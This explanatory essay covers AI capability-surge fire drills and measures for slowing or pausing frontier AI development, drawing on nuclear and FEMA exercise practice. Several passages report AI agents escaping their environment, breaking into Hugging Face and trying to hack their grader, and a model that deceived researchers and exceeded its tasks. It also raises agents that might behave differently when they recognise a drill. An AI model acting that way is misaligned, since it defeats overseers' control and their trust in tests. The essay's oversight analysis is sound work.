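Playing a game once can reveal that the players lack information they need. If a company's leaders discover that none of them knows who may stop a training run at night, that problem exists outside the game too. But even a hundred games would not show how likely a surge is, or whether those leaders would stop the training when it mattered. Girven made a similar distinction for RAND's exercises, whose stated goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

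Outcomes are less trustworthy because they depend on how well people imitate someone else. Ross Gruetzemacher and the other designers of Intelligence Rising noticed that even American players found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. Yet Axios reported that who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game. Europeans and Americans usually played the Chinese officials, and they tended to make them steady and careful about safety. The designers became more accepting of the idea that China might win an AI race, partly because of these games. The games are weak support for that view because they mostly reflect how Western players imagine Beijing would act.

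A game can also be right or wrong because of its design, rather than anything its players do. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress faster than they expected, so that players would take rapid change seriously. By 2024, the faster pace had proved surprisingly accurate. But they had built the game around giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and start-ups ended up producing many of the best AI systems.

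Players often change their opinions after a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought theirs had made radical change seem possible to people who had found it too speculative to discuss, and had taught them some humility about planning. These were the facilitators' impressions, and a more rigorous study was under way. Even if that study confirms the impressions, a vivid exercise can convince people of something false as easily as something true. For a company, a better test would be whether it fixed the problems that came up and whether the same people handled the next exercise better.

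## Designing a fire drill for a sudden capability surge

Anthropic's May agenda lists the fire drill alongside three related questions about AI research automation: how people can see and control what AI systems do while those systems are improving themselves, how a company can measure the overall speed of its AI research, and at what points someone could slow down an intelligence explosion that had already begun. A drill depends on the answers to all three, because it needs a measurement to trigger the alarm, and the participants need both the authority and the means to slow the research.

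Anthropic meant the drill to test company leaders, boards and governments, whereas existing exercises, such as RAND's, usually concentrate on one of these groups. Anthropic also asked whether governments or companies should have the power to slow an intelligence explosion, but left the question open. A drill can show who would end up using that power if nobody had decided beforehand, though it can't settle who should have it.

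The agenda also includes a question about crisis communications. The American president had a hotline to the Kremlin during the Cold War, and Anthropic suggested that an equivalent for AI might connect a company to a government, or two companies to each other. Jack Clark told Axios that rival nations had found ways to talk about a technology that threatened everyone, and would have to do so again. A drill is an easy way to check whether such a line exists, because participants have to use it.

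The institute's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, specifies that a credible pause needs a trigger, a condition for ending it, and someone to adjudicate, though it contains no design for a drill. The essay is about several developers pausing together, but a company deciding whether to hold back a single training run would need the same three things. Anthropic also promised in the essay to hold conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and to publish the results.

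### Judgement and procedure

Anthropic used "fire drill" and "tabletop exercise" for the same event, but emergency planners distinguish between them. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), guidance from the US emergency agency FEMA, defines a tabletop exercise as a discussion and advises facilitators to remind players that nobody will hold their decisions against them. A drill tests a single operation in realistic conditions, and evaluators compare the result with an established standard. In functional and full-scale exercises, several teams respond in real time. Full-scale exercises move real people and equipment, while functional exercises usually only simulate this.

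Participants in a tabletop exercise at an AI company might all agree to stop a training run without discovering that the only engineer with permission to stop it is on a flight. A drill might show that engineers can stop any run within four minutes, but not whether the chief executive would give the order. To test both the decision and the shutdown, the company needs something close to a functional exercise, in which leaders make the decision and staff carry it out on a harmless test job.

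FEMA recommends working up to this through a series of increasingly complex exercises. It also says clear plans and procedures need to be in place before a drill, which may be a problem for AI companies. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* cites a finding by Guidelight AI Standards, a safety organisation, that few of the top labs have published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control. Some may have plans they haven't published. A company with no plan should begin with what FEMA calls a workshop, where people write one, because a drill would have nothing to test.

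*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes between training people, exercising plans and testing systems. An AI company could do each separately by teaching managers what the alarm means, having them work through the plan, and checking that the stop command works. However, the guide covers events within a single organisation, so it suits the first hours of a surge, when only the company knows about it, but is less helpful once officials and outside evaluators are involved.

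### What carries over from nuclear plants

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission evaluates a full-scale emergency exercise at each nuclear plant at least once every two years, and plants hold further drills in between. The regulation quoted in the Federal Register (2005) requires exercises to test the timing and content of procedures, the emergency equipment, the communications networks and the system for alerting the public, and to ensure that staff know their duties.

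Every outside authority with a role in a nuclear plant's emergency plan has to join the exercise held every two years. The NRC evaluates the response on the site, and FEMA evaluates the response beyond it. NRC staff also typically take part in four full-scale exercises a year, according to the agency's *Emergency Exercise Schedule*. Joining an AI company's drills would be useful practice for government officials too, because they would learn whom to call and what to ask.

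The NRC allows its inspectors 80 to 85 hours to evaluate each exercise. They assess how the plant conducted it and whether the plant can identify and correct its weaknesses through its own critique. An AI company could easily copy this second check. Suppose an outside observer records ten mistakes during a drill, and the company finds only six of them in its own review. The company then needs to fix all ten mistakes and also the review process that missed four of them.

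Other parts of the nuclear model transfer less well. Engineers know what damage to a reactor core looks like and which instruments would detect it, but a capability surge might at first look like an unusually good month of research. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to a book that advocates halting frontier AI (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*), argues that warnings about AI are unlikely to be clear and will help only people who have already prepared. Developers also have an incentive to play down worrying evidence, even to themselves. One can accept these points without supporting a halt, and they suggest that a drill should begin with news that some players will want to celebrate.

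*If Anyone Builds It* also compares AI with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire's probable cause and redesign the craft. An AI developer may never find out exactly why its model improved or misbehaved. Players in a drill learn the cause afterwards because someone invented it, which may make them too confident that they would learn the cause of a real surge.

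Two years is also much too long between exercises. When the NRC (1996) reviewed its exercise rules, one commenter warned that "a 2-year gap will lessen proficiency", and an AI company's tools and models change far faster than a reactor does. A plan written before this summer, when agents at OpenAI began to work more hours than the human staff, might assume that people could take over if the company switched the agents off. Quarterly drills would be more sensible, with an extra one after any large change in how the research is done.

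The NRC's staff also clarified in 1996 that plants don't have to rehearse severe core damage or a release of radiation every year. An AI company should likewise run some drills in which the alarm turns out to be false. Otherwise players will learn to expect every alarm to be real, and they won't practise standing down.

### The parts of a drill

The drill should have an objective specific enough that the company can fail to meet it. For example, the objective could be that within 36 hours of an alert, someone with the authority decides whether the next training run will start, and that staff can carry out the decision before the start time. "Prepare for an intelligence explosion" is too vague. The company should also write down which procedures it is testing and which it is only pretending to use.

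The trigger should arrive the way a real one would, for example as an alert to the engineer on call. If the chief executive opens the exercise with a briefing, the company won't find out whether the alert would have reached them. Every message should be clearly labeled as part of an exercise, in case someone outside the drill sees it.

The players should be the people who hold the jobs being simulated, or the deputies who would fill in for them at night. Each player should start with information that the others lack, as they would in a real surge.

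| Player | Main decision | What this player knows at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Head of research | Whether the gain is real, and which experiments would explain it | What the researchers changed recently |
| Head of security | Whose access to restrict | Recent unusual activity on the network |
| Head of safety | Whether the safety evidence is still good enough | Results of behaviour tests on the latest model |
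| Chief executive | Whether to delay the training run | Promises to customers and investors |
| Board member | Whether to support or overrule the chief executive | Nothing, until someone calls |
| Government contact | Whom to inform in government, and what help to offer | What officials have heard about other developers |
| Outside evaluator | Whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion | Results of independent tests |

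The outside evaluator in the table, such as someone from METR, is a player who assesses the company's models. People who aren't playing have to assess the drill itself, since players can't judge their own decisions fairly. At least one observer should stay with each important player, note the time of every decision and compare the decision with what the written plan requires.

Injects keep the exercise moving. FEMA advises planners to list each one in advance with its sender, recipient, expected action and time. Planners can also keep spare injects in case the players get stuck. An inject is useful only if it forces a choice. The chief executive has something to decide if told that a customer will leave on Monday unless the new model is ready, but not if told only that a rival has released a model.

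Most tabletop exercises squeeze days or years into an afternoon, which distorts how long the players' responses appear to take. If a four-hour session covers 48 hours, a ten-minute phone call uses up two hours of the simulated crisis, and the players seem much slower than they are. A drill that measures delay should therefore run in real time. Between injects, players can do their ordinary work or sleep, as they would be doing when a real alarm came.

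Afterwards the company writes what FEMA calls an after-action report, which documents strengths, weaknesses and corrective actions. Each corrective action should have a named owner and a deadline. A few weeks later, the company should test for the same weakness using a different scenario. If the first drill showed that nobody could reach the board at night, running the same script again would mainly test whether people remembered it.

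### An illustrative drill

The company and all the numbers in this example are invented. At 18:00 on a Friday, an internal dashboard shows that the company's training software has become 29% more efficient in three weeks. The usual gain over three weeks is 6.5%, which is equivalent to tripling in a year. Because efficiency compounds, the right comparison is between logarithms:

pace = ln(1.29) ÷ ln(1.065) ≈ 4 times normal

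In the scenario, the next large training run starts in 48 hours and will use the improved software. The cause of the apparent surge might be a discovery by one engineer, a series of changes by research agents, or extra chips for experiments. It might also be a measurement error, because a model that has seen the test text during training will seem to have learned more efficiently. The organisers write down the cause beforehand and give it to an observer in a sealed envelope, so they can't change it later to suit the players' actions.

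| Hour | Inject | Recipient | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The dashboard sends an automatic alert | Engineer on call | Wake the head of research, or wait for Monday's meeting |
| 3 | A researcher finds test text in the training data, enough to explain half the gain | Head of research | Close the alarm or keep investigating |
| 8 | Logs show that agents wrote most of the recent changes and people read one in twenty | Head of safety | Restrict the agents, or keep using them to investigate |
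| 14 | A reliable contact reports that a rival is three weeks behind | Chief executive | Keep or drop the Sunday start |
| 20 | The chair of the board is unreachable until Monday | Chief executive | Act alone, find another director or wait |
| 26 | An unfamiliar account copies the new training code | Head of security | Cut off access, perhaps for the investigators too |
| 32 | The outside evaluator needs 72 more hours to check the gain | Chief executive | Start without the result or delay the run |
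| 40 | An official asks whether anything unusual is happening | Government contact | What to disclose while the cause is unknown |
| 46 | An order arrives to stop a test job that stands in for the run | Engineer on call | Whether the order is genuine, and how to carry it out |

The inject at hour 3 lets the head of research dismiss the alarm as a measurement error. But if the test text explains half the gain on the logarithmic scale, the software has still become about 14% more efficient, which is twice the normal pace. At Anthropic, a sustained doubling in overall progress might cross its threshold. An observer should note whether anyone calculates the remaining gain before closing the alarm.

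At hour 8, the choice that looks safest makes the investigation harder, because the agents that may have caused the surge are also the only ones that can read three weeks of logs in a day. The players could restrict the agents to read-only access or use an older model for the investigation. If nobody knows whether either option is possible, the written findings should include that.

The report about the rival is realistic. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critique of the company, predicted that Anthropic would end up with a lead of less than a month. If the players wait for the outside evaluator, the run starts 56 hours late, which uses up a ninth of a three-week lead. The delay may be worthwhile, but the players should work that out instead of assuming that any delay loses the race.

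If the leaders decide to go ahead with the run, the organisers send the stop order themselves at hour 46, so that the drill tests the stop procedure either way. The engineer should at least have to find the right job, verify that the order is genuine, stop the job and confirm that no agent has restarted it.

The observers should mark the players on whether they knew which facts they lacked and chose something they could reverse, not on whether they guessed the cause. Starting or delaying the run doesn't by itself show how well a team reasoned, since it may start on time for good reasons or delay out of panic. If the players delayed the run, they should also have said what evidence they would need to start it and who would judge that evidence.

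### The cost of a delay

The observers should record how long the company takes to detect the surge, to decide what to do and to stop the test job. They can convert the total into ordinary progress:

ordinary progress during the delay = acceleration factor × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose the faster pace in the example began 21 days before the alert, the leaders took 30 hours to decide, and the engineer took two hours to stop the job. The total delay is a little over 22 days. At four times the normal pace, the company made about 89 days' worth of ordinary progress in that time, 84 of them before the alert. Improving the dashboard to detect the change sooner would therefore help this company much more than speeding up the leaders' decision.

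A drill that begins with an alert can't measure how long people take to notice a surge. To test that, organisers would have to feed invented results into a copy of the dashboard over several weeks and see when somebody noticed. Someone would also have to watch for researchers making real decisions based on the false numbers.

The table applies the same calculation to waiting time alone.

| Wait | Progress at 2× the normal pace | At 4× | At 10× |
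|---|---|---|---|
| One night (12 hours) | 1 day | 2 days | 5 days |
| 48 hours | 4 days | 8 days | 20 days |
| Two weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 20 weeks |

At ten times the normal pace, a company makes twenty weeks of ordinary progress during a two-week wait for a board meeting. If the pace also grows exponentially and doubles during those two weeks, the company makes about 29 weeks of ordinary progress before the board meets.

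However, this progress happens only if the research continues while everyone waits. A company could let its head of safety hold back a new training run until the board had met. The board would then decide whether to continue, and if it were slow, the company would lose chip time and some of its lead over rivals rather than control. A drill could show whether people would use this power against the chief executive's wishes.

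False alarms cost something too. If the run in the example uses 50,000 chips at $2 an hour, and they stand idle for 56 hours, the bill is:

50,000 × $2 × 56 = $5.6 million

Under the rule for acting on uncertain alarms, if wrongly starting the run would do about $550 million in harm, 99 times the cost of a needless delay, the company should delay once the chance of a dangerous surge exceeds 1%. Nobody can reliably estimate that harm, and the $5.6 million estimate for the delay leaves out customers' annoyance and the staff's reduced trust in the next alarm. But the company could use the chips for other work during the delay, which would reduce its cost. Asking players to write down their estimates of the harm and the cost of delay during the drill would show whether they disagree about the danger or only about the cost of delay.

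### Objections to drills

One objection is that drills are publicity. A company that rehearses for an intelligence explosion tells investors that its technology may be powerful enough to cause one. A Fudan University analysis noted that Anthropic had called for an industry-wide slowdown while speeding up its own stock-market listing, which led observers to connect its safety advocacy with its valuation. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's writing on self-improvement.

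A drill run partly for publicity can still be useful, but outsiders need a way to tell whether it was serious. An announcement that the drill took place is very weak evidence of that. A company could publish how many weaknesses it found, how many it fixed by the deadline, and how many came back in the retest. These numbers would sometimes be embarrassing, so a company interested only in publicity would probably not commit to releasing them.

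Leaks are a more practical worry, since a list of everything that went wrong would help an attacker. In October, Mowshowitz was discussing a draft AI bill that had leaked from Anthropic. According to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, one safety researcher's public warning about what the company believed caused a stir on Wall Street and in Washington, and threatened to complicate its share offering. A leaked drill message saying that progress had reached four times its normal pace could do the same if readers thought it was real.

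Such mistakes would be less likely if the company labelled every message and used invented names for the models. It could also describe the technical weaknesses in a separate document that few people see. But secrecy also helps a company hide failures that are merely embarrassing. The company could limit this without publishing the details by giving an outside evaluator the full findings and the right to say publicly whether the company's summary is fair.

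Organisers may also write a script in which the company succeeds, because they work for the people they are testing and may not want to show the board that its chief executive froze. If a company passes every drill, the drills are probably too easy. To make them harder, outsiders could write some of the injects, the drill could start without warning within an agreed month, and the organisers could remove an important player halfway through. They should also keep the script away from the company's research agents, because agents that read internal documents could recognise the exercise and behave differently.

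The hardest objection to answer is that players in a drill have nothing to lose, so a chief executive can look responsible by delaying an imaginary run. Delaying a real model could lose shareholders billions. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its November share offering, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If a delay reduced that valuation by only 1%, shareholders would lose $15 billion.

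Organisers can add a little pressure by having the finance department estimate the cost of each choice and a board member argue for the shareholders. They could also pause a real but unimportant research job for a few hours, so that somebody's work suffers. This is far less pressure than having $15 billion at stake, so leaders who delay the run in a drill might still start a real one. But if they won't delay even an imaginary run, they are unlikely to delay a real one, and it would be better for the board to learn that from a drill.

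## Ways to slow or stop a surge

When AI systems drive a surge, each new model speeds up the research that produces the next. A developer can interrupt this loop in several places. The times in the table are rough estimates for a company that has already prepared.

| Measure | What it slows | How soon it acts | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay or halt a training run | Arrival of the next model | Minutes to stop a run | Part of the lead over rivals | Research continues, so the run later starts with better methods |
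| Restrict internal use of the newest model | Research that the model would speed up | Hours | Staff work with an older model | Exceptions multiply |
| Cap compute for automated research | Agents and their experiments | Hours | Slower research, perhaps including safety research | Better software does more with the same chips |
| Require human approval for major experiments | Large or risky experiments | A day | Staff time and queues | Reviewers approve without reading |
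| Isolate and secure systems | Theft and escape, more than research itself | Hours to cut connections, months to fix weaknesses | Inconvenience for researchers | Someone overlooks a connection |
| Move staff and compute to safety work | Capability research, gradually | Weeks | Slower progress on products | Agents carry on the work that people left |
| Withhold release | Customers' use and misuse | At once | Lost revenue | The model keeps working inside the company |

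### Delaying a training run

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei said that no safety incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The delay freed people for security work, and the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

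Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". The financial cost depends on how the company uses the chips during the delay. Leaving 50,000 chips idle for six weeks at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $100 million, but a company can instead use them to serve customers or run experiments.

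Those experiments also make a delay less effective. If software efficiency used to triple each year and now improves at twice that pace, six more weeks of research would make the postponed run about 29% more efficient. The safety staff would still get their six weeks, but they would have to prepare for a somewhat stronger model than the one the company postponed.

Developers can also stop a run partway, because they regularly save copies of the model and can resume from the last one. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment in August and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage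 was small, but with more capable agents, pausing after an escape could be too late.

### Keeping the newest model out of research

Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use the model straight away (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

A 14-day wait delays research by less than 14 days, because the previous model keeps working. If research goes g times as fast with the new model as with the old one, then:

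time lost = length of wait × (1 − 1/g)

| Length of wait | Time lost if the new model makes research 1.2× as fast | 2× as fast | 4× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 days | 7 days | 11 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 68 days |

The rule therefore slows research most when a new model is a big improvement, which is when a company most needs the time. But even the largest delay in the top row is short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would postpone that by at most 84 days, and only if all progress stopped during each wait. If each new model doubles the speed of research, the delay falls to 42 days.

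A waiting period also requires somebody to decide which models advance the frontier, and a developer could avoid the rule by training many slightly better models instead of one much better one. The exemption for safety work is sensible, but a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably may also make them better researchers. A log of what the new model did during the wait would let a reviewer check how staff used the exemption.

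### Limiting automated research

Capping compute is the most adjustable way to slow a surge, since engineers can change a project's chip allocation within hours. The effect depends heavily on what they cap. In the Cobb-Douglas model with labour and experiments counting equally, removing half the research agents reduces research effort by only 29%. If a surge had quadrupled the pace of research, the company would have to remove fifteen of every sixteen agents to return to the normal pace. If it cut agents and experiment chips together, it would have to remove only three-quarters of each.

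If agents are plentiful and can't easily replace experiments, removing half of them would barely slow research, while halving the chips for experiments would nearly halve its pace. A company that doesn't know whether this is true of its own research should cap both. It could use the spare chips to serve customers, so the caps might raise revenue for a while.

A fixed cap becomes less restrictive as software improves. If efficiency triples in a year, then after about seven and a half months, half the chips can do as much as all of them could at the start. The company would have to lower the cap regularly or set it in terms of effective compute, which is harder to measure.

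Human approval works only if the reviewers have time to think. If agents propose 200 experiments a day and three people each spend eight hours reviewing them, one reviewer can spend about seven minutes on each proposal. If they review only the 20 largest, they have more than an hour for each, but agents might split a large experiment into several small ones. A small experiment could also lead to a discovery that speeds up training. Approval is therefore better at stopping risky experiments than at slowing research as a whole.

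Isolation and security prevent a copy of a model from running elsewhere after its developer stops, but they do little to slow the developer's own work. Anthropic has put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, and Parekh reported that the company's own models did much of the work of finding the 18,000 security issues. That is a good use of capable models, but the company also needs another way to check for weaknesses that a misaligned model might conceal.

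Moving people takes longer. By the end of November, dozens of Anthropic's technical staff had already left its main capability teams for alignment, security and safeguards, and over 100 more were moving, including several of its most senior capability leaders. In a lab where agents do much of the work, this may slow research less than losing that many people otherwise would. The senior people matter disproportionately, because agents are worst at choosing research directions. Compute has to move with the staff, or the new safety researchers will wait for chips that the agents on their old teams are still using.

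### Withholding release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. These failures affected its ability to work without human help, which observers had expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra's.

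This is evidence that a leading developer will give up a product after bad test results. In the Intelligence Rising games, no team delayed its most advanced system for safety reasons. But OpenAI's decision was somewhat easier than this comparison suggests, because the company still had a strong model to sell in GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The case doesn't show that OpenAI slowed its research. A company that withholds a model from release can still let its employees use it, and the model can help build its successor as well as a released one could. Withholding a model may even speed up research if the chips that would have served customers go to experiments instead. The case also doesn't show that tests will catch a more dangerous model, since one that deceived researchers more skilfully might have passed.

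In November, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Axios reported on 24 November that many no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

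Keeping a model internal protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it is a much weaker precaution against a model that might itself misbehave, because the company's own network contains the code, training data and safety tests for future models. Outsiders would also know less about what the company had. Internal use is safer than release only if the company also limits what the model can access and what work it may do.

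### Stopping alone

In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This would require a reliable way to check on other developers, which doesn't exist yet. The company said it could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less because it would mainly change which developer was in front.

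In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a general pause was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This separate condition doesn't depend on rivals, though Anthropic would have to reach a conclusion that would end its business.

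Critics think a developer shouldn't wait for either condition. Their position is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". In their view, people who believe their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should leave it at once and tell the press and governments why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argued that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that public resignations are an effective way to raise the alarm.

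The argument against pausing, which Anthropic used to defend its policy rewrite in February, is that the least careful developers would then set the pace. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, an essay sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize, argued that a company can take burdensome precautions, such as closer monitoring or a delay when something looks wrong, only if it is ahead, and that if the leaders paused, followers would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also saw no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, and people who accept that have much less reason to stop now.

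The effect of a lone pause depends partly on the next developer in line. If that developer is just as careful, the pause delays dangerous AI by roughly the length of the leader's lead and does little harm. If it is much less careful, the pause gains a few weeks or months but puts a worse developer in the lead. A pause would achieve far more if it persuaded others to follow, but that effect is the hardest to predict. There is slight evidence that they might. Anthropic committed in September to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps to the whole industry. However, giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than pausing.

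A pause can be temporary and partial. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposed that one company stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research, and move the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. The company would resume if nobody followed. It could define the pause by its own teams and projects, which is much simpler than writing a definition that suits every developer.

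Irving also disputed the idea that companies would find a conditional promise easier than stopping. A company that promises to pause when others do has to interpret ambiguous evidence about its rivals' actions, and companies rarely act on such evidence. This is a strong criticism of Anthropic's June statement. A company pausing alone needs to know only what its own staff are doing, although it would still have to judge its rivals when deciding whether to resume.

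A loss of investment could also make restarting difficult. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argued that investment is driving current progress and that investors who lost confidence might not return for a long time, so a pause would probably become a long stagnation. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thought the risk of never restarting was low, and compared the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again.

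Both were writing about stopping AI development in general, which would shock investors much more than a short delay at one company. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons, but shareholders clearly didn't panic.

### Spending a lead on safety

Some people want the most careful developer to get as far ahead as it can, then use its lead to make its model safe before anyone else has one. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of this plan as a last resort. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the two options he prefers: first, a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and second, a pause among the companies that care most about alignment.

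If a leader slows to a fraction f of its rival's speed, its lead lasts for:

time until the rival catches up = lead ÷ (1 − f)

A leading company can't delay dangerous AI for longer than its lead without giving up first place. If it is four weeks ahead and stops completely, its competitors catch up in four weeks. If it continues at half speed, they catch up in eight weeks, but it makes four weeks' worth of progress in that time. Either way, it has delayed its own progress by four weeks.

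The lead may be very short. The critique *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* predicted that Anthropic would lead by less than a month, while Amodei wrote of companies a few months apart. If the lead is three weeks and a new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait would use up seven days, a third of the lead, and a 60-day wait would use up 30 days, more than the entire lead. This may explain why Anthropic adopted the short wait by itself and wants a law to require the longer one.

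An intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily give the leading lab more time. If a follower is one month behind and its research accelerates in the same way a month later, the leader's models may be far better during that month, but the follower still reaches each capability level one month after the leader. The leader would gain time only if it accelerated more than the follower, or if its better models could do more safety work in the same month.

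Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the motive of Alexander's plan as well as the arithmetic. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) argues that the plan is functionally almost the same as openly nationalistic calls for America to win the race. In both, people who consider themselves the good side accelerate so that they will have room to do good later. Rivals can reason the same way, and then everyone accelerates.

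Amodei admitted part of this. He wrote that a leading company can pull others towards better practices but "being ahead also accelerates the field". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that others would copy the race to superintelligence as well as the safety practices. It adds that Amodei had said a company could influence its rivals from second place. The strategy makes most sense for a developer that is already well ahead and has a specific list of safety work to do with the time. It is a poor justification for speeding up to try to gain a lead.

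### Slowing together

Competition gives each lab a reason to continue even if all of them would prefer to slow down. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In a two-lab version, both labs would rather slow down together than race, but each would gain most by racing while the other slowed, so each has a reason to race whatever the other does. A lab escapes the dilemma if it fears the technology enough to slow down regardless, or if someone can enforce an agreement.

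On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to pace automated AI development. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the letter asked for a way to coordinate in future and didn't call for anyone to slow down yet. This probably helped it attract so many signatures, so the total doesn't show how many employees would support an actual slowdown.

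Amodei asked for a pause in September for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He had seen little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now considered models a "gold mine" for such work. He thought even one or two extra years before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

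American companies couldn't gain that much time on their own. Amodei put their usual lead over China at no more than six to twelve months, so under the formula above they could delay their progress by only that much before Chinese developers caught up. The September plan therefore combined coordination among democracies with seeking an understanding with China, while keeping controls on chip exports. Some agreements between American companies would also need government support, because the law limits how far competitors may coordinate.

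The November essay proposed legislation requiring companies at or near the frontier to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and to admit outside evaluators. The government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) had compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed a power to block or reverse their release. The November proposal covers much more of the self-improvement loop.

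It also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Another rule would block training or deployment above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Häggström objected that Amodei wouldn't adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and others would do the same.

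David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, argued that the companies should slow themselves down without asking for a system of government approval, and that liability for harm should discipline them (Constantin, September 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Axios later reported that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

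In October, Sacks objected more specifically to a draft bill that Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, which Sacks said would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The objection to a fixed number is reasonable, since computing gets cheaper every year. Lawmakers could raise the number regularly or define the frontier relative to the best current models.

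Liability is a less complete alternative to regulation because courts award damages after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst accidents an uncontrolled surge might cause. Amodei wants to keep liability, but as an addition to regulation. The proposals have had little support so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described their reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

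### Checking that others have slowed

An agreement to slow down is useful only if its members can tell whether the others are keeping it. Anthropic acknowledged that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. Members also have a strong incentive to cheat, because whoever continues in secret could take the lead. Countries have verified arms treaties, but they took decades to build the equipment and trust they needed to do it.

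Data centres are large enough to find, but it is much harder to tell what their chips are doing, since the same chips can run a model for customers one day and train a new one the next. Better software makes a training run easier to hide among a developer's ordinary work, because the run needs fewer chips. If training efficiency triples each year, a run that needs 90,000 chips now would need 30,000 in a year and 10,000 the year after.

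Some slowdowns are also easier to check than others. An inspector could measure a cluster's power use to confirm that a developer has shut the whole cluster down. The inspector would need records of what a new model did, and some assurance that those records were complete, to confirm that nobody had used it for capability research during a 60-day wait. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside the companies, as bank regulators sometimes do with supervisors. The evaluators could check the records and talk to the staff, but only in countries that let them in.

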